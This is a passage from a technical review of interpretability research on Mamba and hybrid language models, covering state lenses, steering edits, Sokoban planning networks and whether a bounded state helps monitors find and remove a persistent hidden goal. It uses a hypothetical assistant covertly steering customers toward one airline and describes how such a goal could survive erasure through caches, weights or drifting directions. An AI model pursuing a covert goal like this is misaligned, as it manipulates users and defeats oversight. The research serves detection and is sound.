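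Mamba-1 and Mamba-3 gave similar but less uniform results. Using the better of their lens versions for each set, Wang and Reid found that the state beat the residual stream on five of the six sets in Mamba-1, five in one Mamba-3 variant and four in another. Adding the two readings improved on the residual stream alone in all six sets for Mamba-1 and in five for each Mamba-3 variant. In all three generations, the layer where multi-step, multilingual and arithmetic concepts were easiest to read came earlier in the state than in the residual stream.

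These comparisons are most reliable within a single model. The Mamba-3 models have only 1.5 billion weights and 24 layers, and the models also differ in training and tokenizers, so a higher score for one generation doesn't show that its design makes concepts easier to read.

### Following "Seattle" through a prompt

For some prompts, Wang and Reid tracked a concept's rank from token to token, because a good score at one token doesn't show that the state keeps the concept. One prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly completes with "Canada".

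At the end of "Needle", both lenses show "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. While the model reads "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream, then returns to first place at the last token of the prompt. In the state of layer 28, it stays in first place throughout.

At "border", the residual stream represents "border" while the recurrent state still holds "Seattle" for later, as a working memory would. But the example doesn't show that Mamba-2 used "Seattle" to reach "Canada". The U.S. state in question is Washington, and a model could get from the Space Needle to Washington without going through the city.

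A question about emeralds gave the opposite pattern. The emerald is the birthstone for May, and Mamba-2 correctly answered with the month's number, 5. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in the state. The model may have computed and used "May" at the same token, with no need to store it, or the state may have held it in a form that the lens can't read. Wang and Reid chose both examples by hand and don't report how often each pattern occurs across the full set of prompts.

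### Eighty-word lists

To test persistence more broadly, Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top five at any layer, then averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. A count can exceed five because different layers can have different top-five words.

The state lens found 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream. One of Mamba-3's lists had 20 countries, then 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. The lens found 6 words after the first 20 items, then 6, 5 and 9 after 40, 60 and 80 items, so the content it could read did not keep growing as the list got longer.

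The gap between Mamba and Pythia is less meaningful than it looks because nobody applied a lens to Pythia's cache, which has entries for every word in the list. The test therefore compares Mamba's main store with a part of Pythia that is not its main store. The same problem affects Nemotron 3.5, the hybrid in the study. The state lens found 3.1 words there, but nobody applied a lens to its cache either.

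The count also depends on the number of layers. With a lens on only 23 of Mamba-2's layers, Wang and Reid found 3.1 words instead of 6.7. Pythia has 32 layers, which gives a word fewer places to appear. But Mamba-3 reached 5.9 with 23 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the whole difference.

Some of the words may also be correct by coincidence. In similar tests on Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that after a few animals, the lens showed many animal names, including ones that came later in the list. A state that contained only the idea of "cities" could likewise rank "London" and "Tokyo" near the top, and both would count as remembered if they had already appeared.

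Afendulev and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of blurring in two hybrid models. They gave the models a list of words related to sleep, such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", then kept only the recurrent state and asked whether "sleep" had been in the list. The models often answered yes. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely did when only one of its two parts had appeared. With only the KV cache, they correctly rejected both kinds of false item. These models could use their attention layers for exact recall during training, so a pure Mamba model may store individual words better.

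Wang and Reid asked no question after the list, so these results don't measure how many words a model could repeat. Earlier work on associative recall showed that a state can hold far more than seven words. An 80-word list is also a few hundred tokens long at most, so the results provide little evidence about memory for a request made 10,000 tokens ago.

### Changing the word a model names

Wang and Reid next tested whether the lens's directions could change a model's output. Their prompts gave some categories with an example of each, then asked for a member of another category, such as a country. If the model would have output "Canada", they edited "Canada" toward a country outside its ten most likely answers, such as "Brazil". They counted the edit as a success if "Brazil" entered the top five. They applied the edits at every token of the prompt, across the middle half of the layers.

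They started from the exchange that Gurnee and colleagues had used, which swaps the amounts of the two words in an activation. This can go wrong when an amount is negative. Suppose the target is "Brazil", the directions for "Canada" and "Brazil" are at right angles, and an activation contains −3 of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil". The exchange gives 1 of "Canada" and −3 of "Brazil", which is further from the target.

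Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the old word toward the new one:

*x*′ = *x* + |*x* · *a*| (*b* − *a*)

The vector *x* is a residual stream vector or a state, and *a* and *b* are unit vectors in the directions for the old and new words. In the example, the result is −6 of "Canada" and 4 of "Brazil".

In Mamba-2, this raised successes from 114 to 333 out of 335 when the researchers edited the residual stream and the state together. When they edited only the state, successes rose from 1 to 258, so the state can affect the output on its own. Edits to the state of the same size but in random directions never succeeded, and neither did reversing the guarded edit.

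| Model | Naming, both edited by exchange | Naming, both edited with guard | Naming, state alone with guard | Two-step answer, state alone with guard | Two-step answer, both with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
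| Nemotron 3.5 | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Pythia (residual stream only) | 242 of 399 | 298 of 399 | – | – | 2 of 90 |

The two methods change the activations by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't show that the guarded edit is more efficient. When Wang and Reid limited the guarded edit to a small fixed size in Mamba-2's state, successes fell from 258 to 49, although the target word still moved up the ranking in 332 of 335 trials. The guard isn't always needed. The same formula without the absolute value succeeded in all 399 trials with Pythia and all 446 with Mamba-1, but it never succeeded in Mamba-2's state.

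Strong edits can also overshoot. In one trial with Mamba-1, "Brazil" rose from rank 20 to rank 1 when the researchers edited the residual stream, and to rank 2 when they edited the state. When they edited both, it fell to rank 11,560, and the model produced the fragment "b".

Wang and Reid also inserted single words into the state, much more forcefully, and began the model's answer for it with a statement that it had detected an injected thought. Nemotron then named the inserted word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in only 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. The test shows that a word in the state can reach the output, but it does not establish that a model notices changes to its own state, because the supplied opening already said that it had.

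### Changing what a model works out

An edit that makes a model say "Brazil" may only make that word more likely. Two-step questions are a stricter test because the edited concept is not itself the answer. If an experimenter changes the unspoken "Einstein" to "Newton" in a question about Einstein's first name, the model should answer "Isaac".

All four recurrent models output "Newton", the edited concept itself, instead of the requested answer. This was the typical failure when the guarded edit was applied to the residual stream and the state together. In Mamba-2, this edit produced the edited concept in 37 of 90 trials and the requested answer in only 6, compared with 7 for the exchange and 1 without any edit. When the exchange failed, the model mostly kept the first token it would have produced without an edit.

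The models' small size makes these low numbers hard to interpret. Before any edit, Mamba-1 answered 20 of the 90 questions correctly, Mamba-2 answered 25 and Mamba-3 answered 27. A model that can't work out the original answer is unlikely to work out the new one, however its state is edited. But even among the 25 questions that Mamba-2 got right, the guarded edit produced the requested new answer in only 4. For comparison, Wang and Reid quote 47 of 90 from their earlier work on Qwen3.6-27B, a model about ten times the size, with a somewhat different edit.

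In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, including one that also succeeded without the edit. Editing the residual stream as well reduced the number to zero. One question was about an elephant's nose, and the researchers changed the elephant to a snake. With only the state edited, the model gave the requested answer, "tongue", but with both edited it said "snake".

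The residual edit is probably responsible, because it also scored zero alone and made the model say the edited concept in 63 trials. It may push the word so strongly toward the output that the model never applies the second step, though Wang and Reid did not test this. The conflict also depends on the editing formula. Without the absolute value in it, editing the state alone gave 12 requested answers and editing both gave 14.

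Whether an edit changes what a model says is a poor guide to whether it has changed the model's reasoning. The most effective edit for naming a concept was the worst one for getting Mamba-3 to reason with it. State edits can redirect two-step answers, but so far they have done so in a minority of cases and mainly in one model.

### Removing a concept and replacing it

Another way to test whether a model uses what the lens reads is to remove it. At each token and in each of 33 middle layers of Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions that together best described the state. All 37 of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct.

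This doesn't show that Mamba-2 can work without the readable part of its state. The residual stream was intact, and the rest of the state may have held a second copy of the information, as in Jiang's experiments with probes.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how removing layers can be misleading. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid, a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. When they zeroed the output of the three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that looks up the answer, the model still answered every question correctly. But that attention layer's weight on the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers made up for the loss.

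They then replaced the block's output at the last token with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model gave that other word's value in 99% of cases, although the question in its own prompt hadn't changed. Replacing the output of any other recurrent block had no effect. Copying the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, so the state held the word the model was supposed to look up, and the attention layer used it.

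Replacing a state with one from a matched prompt is therefore a better test of whether the model uses the information in it than removing part of the state. But replacement is less specific than an edit along a lens direction, because it also changes everything else that differs between the two states. In this experiment, the prompts differed only in the word they asked about, and the state had to carry that word for only a few tokens. An investigator looking for something unknown in a long conversation would have no matched prompt to copy a state from.

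## What a persistent goal is and where a network can hold one

Copying a recurrent state from a matched prompt can show that a model uses one known word a few tokens later. A persistent goal has to last much longer and may not correspond to any single word, so an investigator first needs to know what would count as such a goal.

### What counts as a persistent goal

Suppose a travel assistant steers every customer toward one airline, changing its arguments to suit what the customer says. If a customer says the airline is too expensive, the assistant mentions the free baggage. If the customer asks about trains, it brings the conversation back to flights.

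A persistent goal is an internal condition *G* that meets three requirements:

1. While *G* is present, the model's output tends toward one outcome, and if something blocks one route to it, the output shifts to another route.
2. Changing *G* and nothing else changes the outcome or ends the pursuit of it.
3. Both remain true over many tokens, without anyone restating the goal.

The first requirement rules out simple habits. A model that writes French only because the last few messages were in French will probably switch to English when a user pastes in a long English document. A model with the goal of answering in French would return to French. The second requirement rules out concepts that a lens can read but the model doesn't use. The third has no natural threshold, so researchers should report how many tokens each result covers. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything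 or to be aware of the goal.

Several other things can look like a persistent goal:

| | In the airline example | How it differs from a persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered fact | The customer has $400 to spend | It affects the output where the budget matters, but favours no outcome by itself |
| Instruction in the text | "Recommend this airline" in the prompt | It can produce a goal, but a model can also store it without following it |
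| Plan | Mention the baggage first, then the price | It consists of particular steps, and the goal remains if they fail |
| Standing disposition | Refusing to help with a forged passport | The weights produce it afresh whenever such a request appears |

A network can retain an instruction without pursuing it as a goal. Afendulev and colleagues' hybrid models, for example, correctly named French as the requested language and then replied in English. Goals are harder to distinguish from standing dispositions. A disposition is a roughly fixed response to one kind of input, whereas a system with a goal varies its response to reach the same outcome, and many real behaviours will fall between the two.

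### Weights, text and state

The assistant's preference for the airline could come from its weights, if its developers fine-tuned it on conversations that favour the airline, or from a line in the prompt.

A goal held in the carried state is harder to define, because the state normally comes entirely from the weights and the text. To test whether the state still makes a difference on its own, an investigator can take one state from the conversation and another from a matched conversation without the goal, then continue both with the same weights and the same new text. If only the first continuation favours the airline, the first state holds the goal at that point, wherever the goal came from.

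A goal can also depend on both weights and state. In Loos and Eberle's model, which was fine-tuned to answer in German, clearing the cache would remove the effect only until the model processed more text and its weights recreated the effect in the cache.

### Erasing the state once

A simple test can distinguish a goal that the weights keep renewing from one that only the state preserves. The investigator lets the model run until the behaviour is established, erases the state at one token, and then observes the model without intervening again.

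Imagine that a single number *g* in the state measures the push toward the airline. The layer keeps 90% of it at each token, and the weights add 0.1 whatever the text contains:

*g*ₜ = 0.9 *g*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1

At each token, the layer loses 10% of the number and the weights add 0.1, so the number settles at 1. If the investigator sets it to zero, its value *n* tokens later is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% of the settled value after 10 tokens and 90% after 22. If the weights added nothing, it would stay at zero.

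| Tokens since the erasure | Erased, weights add 0.1 | Erased, no input | Not erased, no input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 22 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 44 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The last column shows why the test needs a comparison run without the erasure. With a retention of 0.9 and no input, the signal would have nearly disappeared after 44 tokens anyway. To preserve half of a signal over 10,000 tokens through the state alone, the layer would have to keep about 99.993% of it at each token.

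How fast the signal returns depends only on retention. With a retention of *r*, the share recovered after *n* tokens is 1 − *r*ⁿ, no matter how strongly the weights write the signal. At a retention of 0.999, only about 10% has returned after 100 tokens, and reaching 90% takes 2,302 tokens. An investigator who stopped measuring after 100 tokens might wrongly conclude that the weights were not involved. Real Mamba layers would not follow this smooth curve, because both their retention and the amount they write change with every token.

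### What the test cannot show

In a pure Mamba model, erasing the entire carried state is the same as starting a new conversation with the remaining text, because every conversation begins from the same empty state. An investigator can therefore run this version of the test by deleting everything before a chosen token. The result shows whether the behaviour depends on anything earlier, but not whether it depends on a goal, because the deletion also removes ordinary facts, such as a door code given at the start of the conversation.

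The behaviour could return after the erasure even if the weights don't supply the goal. The customer's next message might mention the airline, or the model might pick up the topic from what it wrote just after the erasure. Repeating the test with several unrelated continuations would help to distinguish these cases from a goal that the weights supply.

Erasing only part of the state may leave the signal in lower layers or, in a hybrid model, in the cache. If the signal then comes back from there, it looks just like one that the weights have rebuilt.

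A goal may still be in the weights even if it doesn't reappear after the erasure. For example, the fine-tuned travel assistant might favour the airline only after a customer names a destination. If no customer names one after the erasure, the goal won't reappear during the test.

### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

The clearest evidence that a recurrent network can store future behaviour in its state comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

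Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, and each layer's state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in the part researchers usually probe. For each move, the network runs through its layers three times and then picks a direction. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They trained one set of linear probes to predict whether a box would leave each square and, if so, in which direction the next one would move. A second set predicted how the player would next enter each square. The probes were given only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, but they did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding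 the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little, so the network seems to store these predictions square by square.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate with each extra pass through the layers. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

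Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, and added the probes' directions to the state so that it represented the long route. The player took that route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and boxes took it in 56 to 81%. Adding random directions of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases on average. But the researchers repeated part of the edit at every move, so the experiment doesn't show how long a single change would last.

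Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they edited the state to send a box in another direction, the box moved that way in 49% of cases. The edit often failed when the new push would have left the box stuck.

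The same study includes the closest result to an erase-once test. When the researchers imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The edit changed only one square, however, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the rest of the state still contained information that contradicted it. So although the goal appears to have outlasted the plan, the better plan may have come partly from the remaining state rather than from the weights and the board alone.

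### Channels that store future moves

The plan can be read without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the state, 32 in each of three layers, and found that 59 directly represent movement. For example, a "right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover later moves. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has passed.

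To test whether the channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed it from the board and the other channels. This removed what the channel had carried over but still let it take part in short-term calculations. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

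This is good evidence that the network depends on what those channels store. However, the researchers appear to have cleared the channels at every step rather than once, so the network could not rebuild a plan and keep it.

Editing the channels also worked better than editing along the earlier probes' directions. Editing the player's movement channels produced the intended action in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe. For box movements, the figures were 86% and 83%. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

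Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the weights build a route. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and remove it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. This changed the group's view from their 2024 study, in which they had found no sign of several plans existing at once. The main findings also held in four other networks that they trained separately.

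They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Even if that is right, they found a plan in the state, not a goal. The tendency to push boxes toward targets is in the weights, and the targets are visible on the board at every move. The preference for short routes also seems to be in the weights. The path channels don't record a route's length, and the network tends to choose short routes because its weights finish connecting them sooner. If the state were completely erased once, the network should be able to work out a new plan from the board, as it does at the start of a level.

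*HRM-Agent* (2025) describes another recurrent network that navigates mazes. Its internal state settled faster when carried over from the previous move than when reset. The state also changed more before settling when the maze had changed. Both results could mean that the state contains a route to the goal, or that it mostly describes the maze and the player's position, which usually change little between moves.

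### Why the Sokoban result may not carry over to Mamba

The search was unusually easy in the Sokoban network because its state has a separate place for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where a plan for that square was likely to be. A Mamba layer's state has no such layout, and there is no obvious set of 59 channels to inspect.

The two kinds of network also update their states differently. In the Sokoban network, a layer's new state depends nonlinearly on its old one, and the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer. A route in the state can therefore extend itself, and if a piece is missing, the rest may restore it. A Mamba layer's writes don't depend on its own state, and higher layers can affect lower ones only through the chosen token. A signal in a Mamba layer lasts only if it decays very slowly, or if the text or the layers below keep supplying it.

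The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million weights and performs a single task. A language model has to use the same state for many purposes at once, so fewer of its channels may have a single clear meaning.

The Sokoban network doesn't need to store its goal, because every observation shows the targets. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrent layers. This suggests that planning on a fully visible board doesn't require state carried between steps. A task would model the safety concern better if it showed the goal once, then hid it for the many steps needed to reach it.

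### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Transformers have no recurrent state, but they could store preparations for the future in the cache. Training might seem to discourage this, since a model is scored on how well it predicts the next token. But each cache entry also affects later predictions, and training adjusts the weights to improve those too. If *θ*ᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token *i*, and *ℓ*ⱼ for the prediction error at token *j*, the total training signal is:

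Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂*ℓ*ⱼ / ∂*θ*ᵢ

The terms with *j* greater than *i* reward computing something now that will be useful later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation is breadcrumbs, where the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for later tokens. These models can still use information from earlier tokens, but training never rewards them for preparing for later ones.

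The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model receives a random number at each step and occasionally has to add up the sines of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives usually doesn't help with the current step, but a small model can't compute all ten at the end. When the model had to give the sum at 30% of steps, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

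Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means about 13% higher perplexity. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of using them. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In Pythia models, pre-caching became more important as size increased, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. All the texts were only 64 tokens long.

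*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the comparison on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap. The normal models had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic models 3.29, which means the myopic models had more than twice the perplexity. The myopic models formed simple grammatical features about as well as the normal ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracks how far into a story a passage is.

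They also identified a third reason why a model may compute something it doesn't need yet. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a feature that is useful at one token tends to appear at others. A feature that seems to anticipate the future may therefore not be there for that purpose.

In the larger Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

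*Q* = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

Features with a very high or very low *Q* often related to code or to the formal structure of a text. The features most useful for predicting tokens up to five places ahead tended to have a low *Q*, which the researchers regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But five tokens is a very short distance for a goal. A condition that steered a whole conversation should have a high *Q* if the measurement covered enough text, so *Q* might help investigators choose which features to examine.

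### Do models prepare for words they are about to write?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning for a future word only if its internal representation of that word has two causal effects. The representation must make the model produce the word later, and it must also make the model choose earlier words that lead up to it. They require these effects because a future word can be found in a model's activations even if the model isn't planning for it. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output without any plan.

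Their simplest test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Of the five Qwen3 models whose internal features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models with 4 and 8 billion weights choose "an" where they had chosen "a". These models were preparing for a word they had not yet written, but only for that one word.

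Rhyming couplets test whether a model can hold a goal over a longer distance, because the second line has to end with a rhyme for the first. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) summarizes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that used the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In a test on 25 poems, inserting a different planned word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems.

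Qwen3 models did less of this. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme did not make it easier to reach. The models represented the sound they needed but seldom built the line around a particular word.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models writing rhyming couplets use the rhyme information that probes can read at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the activations at the original rhyme word were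 replaced.

Most of the tested transformers therefore don't store a usable plan at the line break. They keep the rhyme word in the cache and look it up when they need it. Mamba can't look back in this way, so it would have to carry the sound in its state through the second line. Recurrent models might need to store such constraints when transformers don't, but none of these studies tested a recurrent model.

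### How far ahead the evidence reaches

In ordinary text, the signal about upcoming words fades quickly. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token several places ahead, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, the probes did much better.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a property for a probe to predict. They compressed a small transformer's activations before its answer into one code, *A*, and its final activations at a later token into another, *B*. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

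*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The measure is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other. For text from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the model had to find a path through a network of points, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths it was even higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, which might mean that the model worked backward from the destination. The measure can show that two sets of activations are related, but not that one causes the other.

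A chain of thought lets a model write down intermediate results instead of working everything out in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the final answer is already present in the activations while the model is still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The accuracy of a probe predicting the answer from the activations stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On easier questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer.

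These results don't rule out long-lasting goals. They measure how far ahead a model chooses particular words or answers, but a goal such as "answer in French" or "favour this airline" fixes almost none of these in advance. It only has to influence each choice when the model makes it. A model could therefore plan only a few tokens ahead and still pursue one outcome through a long conversation.

A model's own text can also strengthen and sustain a tendency that its activations only weakly specified at the start. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well two models' activations predicted future tokens as the models generated a series of random samples. The predictions were much weaker for more distant tokens, but they improved as each model's output accumulated in the context. By the end, they explained nearly 80% of the variation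 for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

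## Whether a bounded state makes a goal easier to find and suppress

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have located a persistent goal in a recurrent language model or removed one. The Sokoban studies and *HRM-Agent* found plans or routes in small networks that play games. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) comes closer, with a language model that carries a subgoal and replaces it every few steps, but the designers had built in a place for the subgoal, so nobody had to find it. Holding each subgoal for three steps lowered the model's prediction loss from 1.640 without subgoals to 1.544, while replacing it at every step raised the loss to 1.674.

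Both sides of the argument therefore rely on how the architectures work and on experiments with facts, words and instructions.

### The case that a bounded state helps

The case has four premises:

1. Whatever a model keeps from earlier tokens, other than the text, has to pass through the state.
2. The state has a fixed size and a fixed place.
3. A goal in the state lies along a stable direction.
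4. Removing that direction leaves no other copy.

If all four were true, an investigator could identify the direction once, look for it in the same array of numbers at every token, and subtract it wherever it appeared. Paulo and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a compressed state would make recurrent models easier to steer, but their results didn't support this.

In a pure Mamba model, all information from earlier tokens has to pass through the state, if "state" includes the last few inputs to the short convolution. But the same is true of a transformer and its cache, so this alone gives recurrent models no advantage. A goal also doesn't need to pass through the state if the weights can produce it afresh. The travel assistant from the previous section could favour its airline whenever a customer mentions a trip, without having stored that goal in its state. Some goals do need memory, such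 as returning to an offer that the customer turned down an hour ago, so the argument applies only to goals that depend on earlier tokens.

The state of Mamba-2 2.7B holds 42 million numbers however long the text is, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's cache grows with each token and holds about 655 million after 10,000 tokens. A monitor could therefore read the same places in Mamba-2's state at token 100 and at token 100,000.

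But a small state can still be hard to interpret, just as a zip file is much harder to read than the larger document it was made from. The state is also small only in comparison with a long cache. One layer of Mamba-2 2.7B has a state of 655,360 numbers. With that many inputs, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 conversations into two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random, so only a test on new conversations shows whether the probe has found anything. A long cache is larger in total, but its entry for one token in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has only 2,048 numbers.

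### Whether a goal would keep the same direction

Steering vectors and the state lens both use fixed directions in the state, and both can change what a model says. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of Gated DeltaNet layers. Each of its features is a rank-one matrix, the same shape as what the layer writes for one token. Young replaced single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the matching feature. At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. A fixed set of directions can therefore stand in for part of what these layers write.

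However, when Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the individual features matched, so an investigator who found a "goal feature" in one run might not find it in the next. In Qwen3.5-4B, the replacement test did no better than chance in the head tested, which Young attributes to how the autoencoder learns.

A stored trace can also change direction as it ages. In the original Mamba, each number in the state decays at its own rate. Suppose a token adds 1 to two numbers, and the layer keeps 99% of one and 90% of the other at each later token. After 20 tokens, 0.82 and 0.12 remain, and the trace has turned about 37 degrees toward the number that decays more slowly, so a probe trained on fresh instructions could miss an old one. An investigator who recorded the fractions kept at each token during the run could correct for the change, but a saved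 state doesn't include them.

### Why a hybrid has another copy

In a pure Mamba model, removing a direction from one layer can leave copies in the other layers. An investigator can still list every place to look, because a 64-layer model has 64 recurrent states and 64 sets of convolution inputs. In a hybrid model, the attention cache adds a copy for every attention layer, and often more at later tokens.

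Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested how much three hybrids, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, depend on that cache. They hid one fact in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked for it. When they switched off all the attention heads while the models answered, accuracy fell to zero in all three. Giving the models the text and the question twice, which can help pure recurrent models, didn't help.

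In RecurrentGemma-2B, they also changed the attention weights on the needle's own tokens:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Needle hidden from attention while the model reads the prompt | 63.0% |
| Needle hidden from attention while the model answers | 3.7% |
| Everything except the needle hidden while the model answers | 85.7% |

Later tokens didn't need to copy the needle through attention while the model read the prompt, but the model needed to read the needle's own cache entries when it answered. An exact copy of a request for French would probably also be stored in the request's own cache entries, and erasing every recurrent state wouldn't remove it.

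In Zeng and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, a recurrent block supplied the word that the attention layer then looked up, so Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval is too strong. Switching off all attention is also a drastic change to a model trained with it. In Jamba, doing so lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 42 points. With 5 of the 32 heads kept in each attention layer, the score fell by only about 6 points.

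*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found a similar division in a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers kept 20 attention heads and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. When they switched off heads one at a time, 11 of the 20 attention heads proved critical for looking up key-value pairs, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. This is partly because they had chosen to keep the 20 heads that contributed most to retrieval in the original transformer.

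For general prediction, the recurrent part can matter more than the attention part. *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model* (Koutsiaris, 2026) reports a perplexity of 315 with attention alone, 239 with the recurrent branch alone, and 231 and 240 for the two versions that combined them. These are single runs of small models with different numbers of weights, so the differences in perplexity could have other causes.

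If an investigator cleared only the recurrent states, attention could also restore the request to them. At the next token, an attention layer could read the request from the cache and add it to the residual stream, and the recurrent layers above would write it into their states again. In Qwen3.8, which has one attention layer after every three recurrent ones, this could start at the fourth layer.

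Pure Mamba models are also less common than hybrids among large models. One current hybrid is Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as combining multi-head latent attention, which keeps a compressed cache, with Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer related to DeltaNet.

### The case that a bounded state makes things harder

The opposite case also has four premises:

1. Compression mixes everything the model has read into the same numbers.
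2. There is no separate entry for each token, so the source of an item is lost.
3. An edit disturbs whatever else shares the edited directions.
4. The weights can write the goal again.

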